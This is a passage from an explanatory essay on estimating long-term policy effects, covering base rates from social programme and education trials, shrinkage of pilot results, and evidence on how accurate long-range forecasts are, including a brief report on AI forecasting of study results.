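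Finally, the policy's backers should name the indicator before the results come in. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* is a checklist of what a medical trial's plan should report about its surrogate. The ministry could publish a similar plan in 2027 that names the two tests it will use, without revealing the questions, and states the weights of 0.2% and 0.3% and the 3% gain in earnings that would justify the cost. If the pupils are then eight points ahead in reading and two in mathematics in 2029, the predicted gain is 2.2%, and the minister can't switch to whichever score has risen most.

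## What do base rates say before any results are in?

When the new reading lessons start in 2027, there will be no test scores to put into a surrogate index, but the minister and her critics will already disagree about the reform's chances. The earlier example used an invented prior probability of 20% for lasting success. A real prior has to come largely from a base rate.

### Building a base rate

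A base rate's reference class is the set of past cases it is calculated from. For the reading lessons, it could be all large social programmes, all school programmes that have been through a randomised trial, or only small-group reading lessons for six-year-olds. A narrower class resembles the reform more closely but contains fewer cases, so its average is less certain. It is best to choose the class before looking at the averages, or supporters and critics will each pick the one that suits them.

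The next step is to count every case in the class, including unpublished ones. The safest source is a list made before the results were known, such as a funder's grant records or a trial register.

A base rate should include both the share of policies that worked and the typical size of the effect. Suppose nine programmes in ten do nothing and the tenth raises earnings by 10%. The average effect is 1%, but none of the programmes has that effect. Someone choosing a single programme needs to know that nine in ten fail, while someone funding fifty may care more about the average.

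### Rossi's iron law

The best-known base rate in social policy is the "iron law of evaluation", which the American sociologist Peter Rossi proposed around 1972. Under this law, the expected net effect in any evaluation of a large social programme is zero. His "stainless steel law" is that better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect. In a footnote reproduced by Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews programme evaluations, Rossi limited the iron law mainly to programmes that established agencies run across a region or a country. He excluded small demonstrations and programmes run by their own designers.

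Rossi later had doubts about the law. In *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered* (2003), he admitted that he had done no empirical research for it and relied on his impression of the many evaluations he had read. He now thought that neither law could "be taken seriously as originally stated", because credible studies had found some programmes effective. But he still believed that most assessments found no effect or a marginal one. He also thought most evaluations came from small organisations without the money or skill to do them properly, and their findings were not credible in either direction.

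Jon Baron and Isabel Sawhill reviewed the ten most recent randomised trials of large federal programmes and found weak or no positive effects in nine, according to Vital City's *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail*. Straight Talk on Evidence reports weak or no positive effects for close to 90% of 90 education programmes tested for the US Institute of Education Sciences, and for about 75% of the job and training programmes tested for the Department of Labor. Brown (2023), in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, calls the iron law somewhat overstated but agrees that failures far outnumber successes.

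These counts support the view that most programmes disappoint, which is weaker than the claim that their average effect is zero. Most of the trials also compared a new programme with the services people would have received anyway. A job-training scheme with no measured effect may therefore be no better than existing courses, even if both are better than nothing.

### Large education trials

Education has the best data for checking the law. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 randomised trials with 1.2 million pupils. The trials came from England's Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) and a US federal centre, two funders that publish every result and test programmes that already look promising.

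The programmes' average effect was 0.06 standard deviations and the median was 0.03, with results ranging from −0.16 to 0.74. American pupils gain about 0.23 standard deviations in reading between fifth and sixth grade, so the average programme added roughly a quarter of a year's progress.

The share of programmes that worked depends heavily on what counts as working. The estimated effect was above zero in 65% of the trials, but significantly above zero in only 23%. The Education Endowment Foundation gives its "promising" label to only about 10% of the programmes it evaluates, since it also requires value for money and availability to schools. The other 77% or 90% did not necessarily fail. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated how much more probable each result was if the programme worked than if it did nothing, and in 40% of the trials the result did not clearly favour either possibility.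 The average 95% confidence interval was 0.30 wide, several times the average effect. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, extended the English data to 2025 and found that the trials had not become appreciably more precise.

The education researcher John Hattie used a different reference class. He combined more than 800 meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.40, nearly seven times as large. Research of that kind tends to overstate the average because some studies lack random assignment, some use tests that researchers wrote to match their own programmes, and disappointing results often go unpublished. The 141 trials are therefore the better class for a ministry that will assign its lessons by lottery and measure the results with an independent exam. Small effects are common even in published trials. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters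 Most*, found that 36% of the effects on standardised achievement in education trials were below 0.05.

### Counting the unpublished trials

Research on nudges shows how far a published record can mislead. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler form, that leaves people's options and financial incentives largely unchanged. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudges in academic journals with the complete records of two American "nudge units", one working with federal agencies and the other mainly with city governments. In one of the units' trials, members of the armed forces received a letter encouraging them to re-enrol in a savings plan, and in another, a city sent postcards asking people to repair their homes.

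The published nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' own trials. The units' figure comes from 126 trials covering 23 million people. It is hard to attribute to a selection of failures, because the units kept a report on every trial they ran. According to an earlier version of the paper (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), 87% of the units' trials had never appeared in an academic publication or working paper.

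Selective publication explains about 70% of the gap, and small samples made it worse. The typical published nudge had 484 people in the treated group, compared with about 10,000 in the units' trials. In a trial as small as the published ones, a measured effect has to exceed four points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, a significant result therefore exaggerates it about threefold. The 2020 version estimated that trials with no significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being written up and published, so the exaggerated results were the most likely to reach journals.

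Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while the units relied on letters and emails. The units' trials had similar or smaller effects when university researchers took part, so academic involvement did not explain the gap.

Nudges can still be worth the money at the smaller figure. The extra 1.4 percentage points was an 8% improvement on the rate without the nudge, and rewording a letter that a city was already going to send costs almost nothing. The same effect might not justify an expensive programme.

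### How much lasts

The averages from large trials mostly describe effects at the end of a programme or soon afterwards, so judging a claim about long-term effects also requires a base rate for how much effects fade. Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, examined 87 randomised trials that measured the same skill at the end of a programme and again at least six months later. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations at the end, 0.21 after six to twelve months and 0.07 after one to two years. Few trials followed participants for longer, and those that did had larger effects at the end of the programme.

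For the first follow-up, at six to twelve months, the best-fitting line was

$$\text{later effect} = 0.06 + 0.46 \times \text{effect at the end}.$$

An initial gain of 0.30 would therefore shrink to about 0.20. Watts and colleagues suggest halving the initial effect as a reasonable guess. Of 199 effects that began above 0.20, only 37 (19%) had not shrunk after a year.

Some of this shrinkage could be regression to the mean after lucky first results. Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out*, tested this and other explanations on 42 studies of pupils at risk of falling behind. Measurement and estimation problems explained only a small part of the fade-out. The pupils kept improving and didn't seem to forget what they had learned, but they improved more slowly than the comparison group. This may be because later lessons didn't build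 on their new skills, or because parents and schools gave them less help once they were ahead.

*Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest base rate for claims about a policy's effects in adulthood. It covers 29 American programmes, tested by random assignment, in which researchers measured children's skills when the programme ended and followed them into adulthood, on average about 14 years later. The average effect per programme was 0.14 standard deviations at the end, 0.06 after one to two years and 0.04 in adulthood.

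We can turn this into a rough base rate for the reading reform, whose supporters promised a 3% rise in earnings. If the standard deviation of earnings is 70% of the average, as in the earlier example, an effect of 0.04 standard deviations is a 2.8% rise. Hart and colleagues' 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a similar new programme should usually fall, runs from 0.00 to 0.09 standard deviations, or from no rise to about 6%. On these figures, the reform has slightly less than an even chance of reaching 3%, so the 40% in the rewritten claim looks reasonable.

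Some evidence supports a lower estimate. The adult outcomes included drug use, schooling and mental health as well as employment, and the programmes lasted two years on average. Less precise studies also reported larger effects, and correcting for this cut the averages by roughly 40% to 90%, although the correction tends to go too far. If the true average were half as large, the expected gain in earnings would be 1.4%, and a gain of 3% would be unlikely. But counting every adult outcome separately, instead of averaging within each programme first, gives a larger effect of 0.11, or nearly 8% of earnings. That method gives more weight to studies that report many outcomes, so it is less suitable for judging a new programme. This base rate is too rough to show whether the right figure is 30% or 50%, but it makes 90% very hard to defend.

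### Shrinking a promising result

Suppose the ministry has already run a small pilot of the lessons. It found a gain of 0.30 standard deviations in reading, with a standard error of 0.15. The result is just statistically significant. It is also five times the average effect in the 141 large trials, so either the lessons are exceptionally good or chance inflated the result.

Shrinkage combines the pilot with the base rate by pulling the estimate towards the average of the reference class. The simplest version assumes that the true effects of similar programmes follow a bell curve centred on zero. The spread of that curve is the prior standard deviation, and its square is the prior variance. The square of the pilot's standard error is the error variance. Then

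$$\text{weight on the estimate} = \frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance} + \text{error variance}}.$$

A prior standard deviation of 0.10 is about right for large education trials. The results of the 141 trials varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.12, and removing the variation due to chance leaves about 0.09. The weight on the pilot is therefore

$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 0.15^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.0325} = 0.31,$$

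and the revised estimate is 0.31 × 0.30 = 0.09. The pilot is still good news, since the chance that the lessons help at all is now about 87%. But the gain is probably much closer to 0.09 than to 0.30.

If the class has an average other than zero, the estimate moves towards that average instead. With *m* for the average of the class, *x* for the pilot's estimate and *w* for the weight, the revised estimate is

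$$m + w\,(x - m).$$

The choice of class matters a great deal when the pilot is small, and much less when it is large:

| Reference class | Average | Prior standard deviation | Revised estimate, small pilot (standard error 0.15) | Revised estimate, large pilot (standard error 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi's iron law | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| The 141 large trials | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
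| A class with more varied effects | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Hattie's average | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

*Both pilots find a gain of 0.30. The prior standard deviations in the last two rows are assumptions.*

Someone who starts from Hattie's average would find a gain of 0.30 slightly disappointing and revise it upwards. Their estimate would still differ from that of a follower of Rossi by 0.28 after the small pilot, but by only 0.08 after the large one, so a bigger pilot would do more to settle the disagreement than further argument about reference classes.

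Results from real trials need this kind of correction. *Quantifying "Promising Trials Bias" in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (2022) examines 22 trials whose results the Education Endowment Foundation considered promising. It estimates that they exaggerated the true effects by 52% or more on average, though they were unlikely to have the direction wrong. As with nudges, this happens because small trials look promising mainly when chance has inflated their results. The paper adds that people often blame poor delivery when a programme does worse in a larger trial, but the first result may have been too high.

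The revised estimate of 0.09 is still for the gain at the end of the lessons. If about half of that gain lasts for a year, the gain after a year would be 0.04 or 0.05.

### Choosing between reference classes

Any policy belongs to many classes. The reading reform is a government programme, a school programme, an early intervention and a form of tutoring, and each class may have a different average. Critics of base rates conclude that the method only replaces an argument about the policy with an argument about which class to use.

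Using base rates does shift the argument to the choice of reference class, but that choice is easier to check. People can look up whether a class includes unpublished results and whether its trials used independent tests. The choice hardly matters if several defensible classes give similar answers, and if they don't, the range of answers is a fair measure of the uncertainty.

There is little reason to expect more of a programme because it starts early, lasts longer or involves parents, though supporters often make that case. Watts and colleagues tested a dozen such features to see whether any predicted which effects would last. Two seemed to help, serving older children and concentrating on a narrow set of skills, but neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Once they allowed for the size of the initial effect, they found fade-out in every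 type of programme. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis likewise found that pupils' age, the subject and the cost of the trial did not significantly predict how large an effect would be. In the English trials, however, programmes did slightly better when tested under ideal conditions than under ordinary ones, which is some reason to expect less of a national programme than of a pilot run by its designers.

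### Rare, very large effects

An average near zero can hide a few policies with large effects, such as removing lead from petrol. Lead damages children's brains, and the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as the United States phased out leaded petrol. Manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans, which contributed to the fall. Medicine has similar examples. Straight Talk on Evidence notes that larger trials overturn 50% to 80% of promising early results in several fields, yet treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol and childhood leukaemia have greatly improved people's health.

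A single bell curve handles such cases badly because it gives very large effects almost no probability. A better prior leaves room for exceptions. For example, it might assume that 95% of policies come from the curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 and 5% from a much wider one with a standard deviation of 0.50. The small pilot's gain of 0.30 would then be revised to 0.10 instead of 0.09. But if the pilot had found a gain of 0.80, the revised estimate would be 0.73, compared with 0.25 under the single curve. An estimate of 0.80 is so unlikely for an ordinary programme that the policy is almost certainly one of the exceptions.

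Before there are any results, the possibility of exceptions helps a policy's supporters much less. If one policy in twenty is exceptional, theirs has a 5% chance of being exceptional unless they have a particular reason to expect more. There was such a reason with lead, because doctors knew it was poisonous and a ban would reduce everyone's exposure without requiring anyone to attend a class or open a letter.

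The case of lead also shows that the iron law's reference class does not suit every policy. Vital City criticises evaluators for concentrating on narrow programmes, which are easy to test rigorously, and neglecting larger changes to whole systems. A ban on a pollutant should be compared with other bans on pollutants, and a tax with other taxes. The evidence on these classes is weaker because governments rarely introduce bans or taxes at random, but it is more relevant than a precise average for tutoring schemes.

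### Effects that take longer to appear

Many trials end within a year or two, so some programmes counted as failures may have succeeded later, as Boston's preschools did. If such cases were common, base rates from short trials would greatly understate how often programmes eventually succeed.

Hart and colleagues found that this pattern was not widespread in their 29 programmes. Effects generally faded in the first two years and then stayed at about the same low level into adulthood. Across the 13 programmes that measured skills after one to two years, those results predicted adult effects quite well, while results at the end of a programme predicted them poorly. Much of that weak link came from Perry Preschool, a small, intensive programme from the 1960s that had the largest effects both at the end and in adulthood. Without Perry, an effect 0.10 larger at the end of a programme went with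 an adult effect only 0.004 larger.

The 29 programmes may not be typical, although their first results were no better than those of other education trials. The evidence is also too limited to rule out late effects in a particular case, but supporters need a specific reason to expect them.

The average long-run effect is small but not zero, and small effects on adult life can be valuable. Hart and colleagues calculate that an effect of 0.05 standard deviations corresponds to about three more people in every hundred going to college. Most trials are too small to detect an effect of that size, so a programme can repay its cost and still be recorded as a failure.

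### Policies without precedents

Sometimes there is no usable record. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest a way to reach a starting figure by thinking about how the effect will differ between people. Suppose a government wants to give every school leaver a savings coach, and its advisers believe that someone for whom the coaching works as intended will save £400 more a year. Real effects will mostly lie between nothing and £400, so the average among people who respond might be £200. Others will never speak to the coach or will ignore the advice. If half do, the average effect is £100. In symbols, if *X* is the effect when everything works and *p* is the share of people whom the policy doesn't affect at all,

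$$\text{average effect} \approx (1 - p) \times 0.5X.$$

Gelman and colleagues propose *p* = 50% as a default for direct interventions in medicine and social policy, which gives a quarter of the hoped-for effect. For marketing, which most people ignore, they propose 90%, which gives a twentieth. These are rules of thumb, and the estimate is only as reliable as the £400 figure it starts from. But the method requires the advisers to state how many people they expect to take part, a number the government can check within months.

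Gelman and colleagues also point out that even a quantity with only one true value, such as the speed of light, belongs to a larger class, the physical constants that people have tried to measure. Almost every policy similarly resembles some earlier one. There may never have been a national savings coach, but governments have often offered people free advice and can find out how many people took it.

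## How accurate are forecasts made years or decades ahead?

The 40% forecast for the reading reform covers 24 years, from 2027 to 2051, and is based mostly on a base rate. Someone who knows the schools and the labour market might improve on that figure, or might only add noise. We could find out by checking old forecasts made over similar periods, but few are in a form that anyone can score.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

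In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that he could learn little from them. Some were too vague to check, and others were precise but nobody had collected the figures needed to check them. For example, one forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The count depends on where each city's boundary is drawn, and the available sources had no figure for 2000.

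Another forecast from 1980 was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The population reached about 6.1 billion. How good the forecast was depends partly on how sure the forecasters were, and they gave no probability or range. Missing by 250 million would be embarrassing if they had been 95% sure of being within 100 million, but not if they had allowed for an error of 500 million.

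How good a forecast was also depends on how hard the question was. Someone who assumed no population growth would have missed by two billion people. Someone who assumed continued growth of 2% a year, roughly the pace in the early 1970s, would have predicted 6.7 billion and missed by 600 million. The forecasters therefore did better than a simple extrapolation. Muehlhauser found that such a comparison was seldom possible, especially because many of the old forecasts were about new technologies with no trend to extend.

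Forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known forecasting exercises ever went back to check the predictions. Debates about long-range forecasting have therefore relied mostly on anecdotes about forecasts that succeeded or failed.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts avoided most of these problems, but his main results covered forecasts of about five years or less. He later wrote that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out", and people often quote this as proof that longer forecasts are hopeless. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Tetlock also asked some questions about the next 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022.

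### Nuclear weapons and borders

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 forecasters how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters about a similar list and added 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region would break away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They counted forecasters as experts if they had specialised in the subject, which gave four nuclear experts in 1988, and eleven nuclear experts and nine border experts in 1997. The others were well-educated generalists.

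On nuclear weapons, the experts' average Brier score was 0.034 and the generalists' was 0.057. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table compares their scores with those of two simple rules. The first always gives a change a probability of zero. The second always uses the share of cases in which a change happened as the probability, though nobody could have known that share in advance.

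| Subject | Years ahead | "No change" every time | True base rate every time | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

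*Brier scores; lower is better.*

Errors grew by about 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year on borders. Some of that growth has nothing to do with the forecasters' skill. Borders changed in 10% of cases within five years and in 23% within 25, and an event that happens 23% of the time is harder to call than one that happens 10% of the time. A fairer measure is how much of the base rate's error the forecasters removed:

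$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecasters' Brier score}}{\text{base rate's Brier score}}.$$

At ten years, the border forecasters removed about 36% of the error (1 − 0.07/0.11). At 25 years they removed only about 12%, while the nuclear experts still removed half. So at 25 years, a forecaster who knew the individual countries was only slightly more accurate about borders than someone who knew only how often borders would change.

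The nuclear experts did well because they were better than generalists at distinguishing which countries would go on to test nuclear weapons. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentators, lists the average 25-year forecasts. Experts gave Pakistan a 71% chance and North Korea 72%, while generalists gave them 51% and 52%. Both countries later tested weapons. Experts also gave lower probabilities to countries that never did, such as Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%). Their largest error was Iran, at 52%, though the generalists were nearly as far off at 46%.

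The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested why expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. A country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for each of them. Borders change for many reasons that vary from place to place, and few people know the separatist politics of both Sri Lanka and Canada. If he is right, long-range forecasts deserve more trust when a policy works through a few well-understood steps, but he offered this explanation after the results were known.

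The forecasters also had to work out how risk builds up over time. If an event has a probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is

$$1 - (1 - f)^T.$$

A 10% risk every five years becomes 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts for the longer periods by less than this. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. The same check works for a forecast about a policy. A critic who puts the risk of a banking crisis at 10% over five years and 15% over 25 must believe that the risk will fall sharply after the first five years, and should be able to say why.

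This is the best long-range record of its kind, but it is weak, and Tetlock and his colleagues call it "surprising we found anything worth writing up". The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round very small risks down to zero, and 65% of answers were zero. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) acquired declared nuclear status in the whole period, and two of them counted in both the 1988 and 1997 rounds. The statistical tests treat the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for each country as separate cases, so they probably make the experts' lead look more certain than it is. Tetlock's team had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance.

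They checked whether the experts had been lucky with Iran. If Iran had built a bomb by 2022, the experts' lead would have grown slightly. If Iran's bomb had also led Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya to build their own, the lead would have shrunk but not disappeared. The result doesn't depend on what happened in Iran, but it comes from one 25-year period and a few dozen people.

### Economic growth, temperature and sea level

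Economists have much longer records to work with, because they can test a forecasting model on the past. For example, they give the model data only up to 1950 and compare its forecast for 1975 with what happened. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Lunsford and West, reports these tests for ten economic variables, including inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. A model is well calibrated if ranges it gives an 80% chance of containing the outcome contain it about 80% of the time. Simple models were reasonably well calibrated up to 25 years ahead, but not at 50.

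A well-calibrated range can still be too wide to be useful. One of the models, the random walk, uses today's value as the central forecast for every future year and widens the range as the horizon grows. If a figure typically moves by two points in a year, it will typically have moved by 2 × √25 = 10 points after 25 years, and an 80% range would stretch about 13 points either way. A government could hardly plan a pension scheme around a range that wide, even if it reflects the uncertainty correctly.

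Climate projections are a better test of whether scientific understanding can improve on a simple extrapolation. In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and his colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. The projections had assumed levels of greenhouse gases and other influences that differed from those that occurred, and when the researchers allowed for this, the number rose to 14.

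This adjustment is justified because it separates two forecasts. A climate projection combines a forecast of emissions, which depends on economics and politics, with a model of how the climate responds to them. Suppose a projection assumes that the warming influence of greenhouse gases will rise by three units and predicts 0.9 °C of warming. If the influence actually rises by two units and the world warms by 0.6 °C, the projected warming was 50% too high, but the model's figure of 0.3 °C per unit was correct.

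The middle scenario in James Hansen's 1988 climate projections overestimated warming by roughly half, mainly because methane and the gases that damage the ozone layer increased more slowly than he had assumed. An official planning sea defences would care about the whole error, but someone deciding whether to cut emissions mainly needs to know whether the model correctly estimates how much warming the gases cause, because that determines what a cut would achieve. Adjusting for the actual gas levels is fair in this case because the modellers had published their assumptions and other scientists measured the gases independently. A minister who blames a failed forecast on conditions that nobody specified beforehand can't justify an adjustment in the same way.

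The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong argued that climate projections had never beaten the simplest baseline, a forecast of no change. In 2009 they and the astrophysicist Willie Soon showed that between 1850 and 2007, no-change forecasts made 50 years ahead were wrong by only 0.24 °C on average. They also tested the warming rate of 0.3 °C per decade that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had projected in the early 1990s. From 1992 to 2008, forecasts based on that rate had about the same errors as no-change forecasts. When the researchers applied the rate to the years from 1851 to 1975, the errors were more than seven times as large as those of no-change forecasts.

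The critics were right to demand a baseline for the IPCC's forecast, and 16 years was too short to separate that forecast from one of no change. But their test on the earlier period, which began in 1851, was unfair because the IPCC's rate assumed a rapid rise in greenhouse gases that had not yet started. Since the early 1990s, the world has warmed by about 0.2 °C per decade, or 0.6 °C in thirty years. The IPCC's rate implied 0.9 °C, which is 0.3 °C too high, but it was closer than the forecast of no change, which was 0.6 °C too low.

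A forecast can turn out nearly right partly because its errors cancel, which gives less reason to trust the same model for the next fifty years. In 2025 the geologist Torbjörn Törnqvist and his colleagues checked the IPCC's sea-level projections from the mid-1990s. The central projection was a rise of about 8 centimetres over thirty years, and the sea rose by about 9. However, the projection had underestimated the water from melting ice sheets by about 2 centimetres, so other errors must have offset part of that shortfall.

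### Forecasts of what a policy will do

These are all forecasts of future conditions. Forecasts of a policy's effect are rarer, and long-range ones are hard to study because researchers would have to wait ten years for the answer.

David Rhys Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger found a way to test long-range forecasts without waiting years for the results. They used seven randomised trials that had started years earlier and whose long-run results, from at least five years after the start, were due soon. Only the early results were available, typically from about two years after the start. Forecasting a ten-year result was therefore like forecasting eight years ahead, but they could score the forecast within months.

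Bernard and Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people, including academics, experienced forecasters with good records on public forecasting sites, and members of the public. The academics and experienced forecasters did better than the public, but neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. The researchers also gave some participants, chosen at random, advice on good forecasting or more detail about the programme and the place, but this did not make the forecasts more accurate.

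In a 2023 update on Manifund, Bernard reported that the experienced forecasters were better than the academics at judging how far off their estimates might be, but no better at naming the most likely effect. All three groups were overconfident. He recruited fewer than the 30 experienced forecasters he wanted, so this comparison rests on a small group.

Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt found more encouraging results in *Forecasting Social Science*. The average forecast was too high but ranked effects fairly well. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, so an official who chooses the most confident-sounding adviser may be choosing a worse one.

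The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. An average forecast can rank policies well but still be too high for nearly all of them. A simple rule such as "expect a small effect" may then come closer to the true effects. Suppose three policies have true effects of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 standard deviations, and forecasters predict 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The forecasters rank the policies correctly, but predicting 0.05 for all three would give a much smaller error.

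Choosing between two policies requires predicting only which will do better, and even that is hard for one person. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked 863 academic experts to forecast results from seven large trials, on subjects ranging from psychotherapy to vaccination. Only 65% of individual experts identified the better of two policies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary citizens probably do worse. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, found that German households were much less accurate than professional economists about the results of an education experiment. Giving the households a well-calibrated number to start from improved their forecasts, as did paying them for accuracy.

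Two trials with follow-ups of about ten years show that experts can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. One tested an aid programme in Sierra Leone that let communities choose and manage their own projects. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) reports that, 11 years after the programme began, there were large, lasting gains in local public goods, such as schools and wells, and in market activity. Local policymakers had expected the programme to achieve more.

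In Liberia, by contrast, experts had expected too little. A trial there enrolled 999 men at high risk of committing crimes and offered some of them eight weeks of therapy, $200 in cash, or both. Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* that, after ten years, therapy alone had reduced robbery, drug selling and other antisocial behaviour by 0.2 standard deviations. This effect was significantly larger than it had been after one year, whereas someone relying on the base rate for fade-out would have predicted a smaller one. One exception doesn't change the base rate much, but it is a reason to allow some chance that an effect will grow.

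AI models can now beat simple baselines at forecasting the results of new studies. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave several models the plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its uncertainty ranges were about the right width, and they were wider for effects that proved harder to predict.

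The model's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is small by the standards of the field but about as large as the average effect in the 141 education trials. An error of that size on adult earnings would be nearly 4% of average earnings, more than the 3% gain that determines whether the reading reform pays for itself. The test also provides little evidence about long-range accuracy, because most trials report their results within a few years. Nobody has yet been able to test a recent AI model on a real forecast 25 years ahead.

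### How fast does accuracy fall?

Forecasts presumably get less accurate as the horizon grows, but it is difficult to measure how quickly because people choose what to forecast. They may attempt a twenty-year forecast only when the subject is fairly predictable. For example, a grant-maker might predict that a charity will still exist in ten years but avoid predicting how many people it will have helped. If its ten-year forecasts are as accurate as its one-year forecasts, that may only be because it picked easier questions for the longer horizon.

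*Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, a post by Bernard for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares forecasts of the same result made at different times. One of his examples is a trial of deworming pills for children in Kenya. An analyst can predict the effect on income after ten years from two years of data, which is a horizon of eight years, or from six years of data, which is a horizon of four. The question is equally hard in both cases, so any difference in accuracy comes from the horizon.

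Bernard applied this to eight trials in poor countries, with horizons of 1 to 20 years. The forecasts came from the surrogate index, corrected for its tendency to underestimate effects. Squared error rose by 0.0009 a year. Over 20 years that adds up to 0.018, a typical error of about 0.13 standard deviations. When he compared different questions instead, squared error seemed to rise almost three times as fast, by 0.0026 a year. Much of that apparent decline in accuracy may therefore have come from the questions being harder at longer horizons.

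The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no decline, or with a decline more than three times as fast as the estimate. Bernard also assumed that a forecast with a horizon of zero would have no error. Researchers may be more likely to follow up a trial for many years if its early results were good, which could make these trials unusually predictable.

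The shrinkage formula turns this estimate into advice about how much weight to give a long-range forecast. The true long-run effects in the eight trials had a variance of about 0.054. If error grows by *g* a year, the weight on a forecast *t* years ahead is

$$\frac{0.054}{0.054 + g\,t},$$

and the rest of the weight goes to the base rate, which Bernard sets at zero.

| Years ahead | Weight if error grows by 0.0009 a year | Weight if error grows by 0.0031 a year |
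|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 64% |
| 25 | 71% | 41% |
| 50 | 55% | 26% |
| 100 | 38% | 15% |

The weight also depends on how much the effects of policies of the same kind differ. True effects varied much less in the large education trials than in these eight, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 (a variance of 0.008). At that level of variation, a 24-year surrogate-index forecast for the reading reform should get a weight of only about 27%, even at the slower rate of growth. When most policies of a kind have similar effects, the base rate is already a good forecast, and an individual forecast has to be very accurate to improve on it.

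The data stop at 20 years, and only the first two rows of the table are close to that range. Rethink Priorities estimates that the weight falls to 10% after 561 years, assuming that error grows steadily. If the growth speeds up over time, the weight falls to 10% after 68 years, and if the growth slows down, after 13,276 years. Twenty years of data from eight trials are not enough to determine which of these is closest, and Bernard himself calls the assumption of steady growth "heroic".

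Tetlock and colleagues ran a similar projection for their own forecasters, fitting a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years. On that curve, nuclear experts forecasting a century ahead would still beat someone who always says 50%, while the border forecasters would lose their advantage soon after 50 years. This projection is also a guess based on three horizons, and always saying 50% is very easy to beat on nuclear questions because most countries never build a bomb.

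Accuracy may fall faster for some forecasts than for others, and for some it may not fall at all. Treisman's research suggests that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict over long periods than short ones. Nobody can predict the year a dictator will fall, but a country that grows rich has more chances to become democratic as the decades pass. Some policies may work in the same way. A cigarette tax might have a fairly predictable effect on lung cancer in thirty years but an unpredictable one on next year's hospital admissions, because the slow damage from smoking is better understood than yearly fluctuations in admissions.

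## Can forecasters be graded before the outcome arrives?

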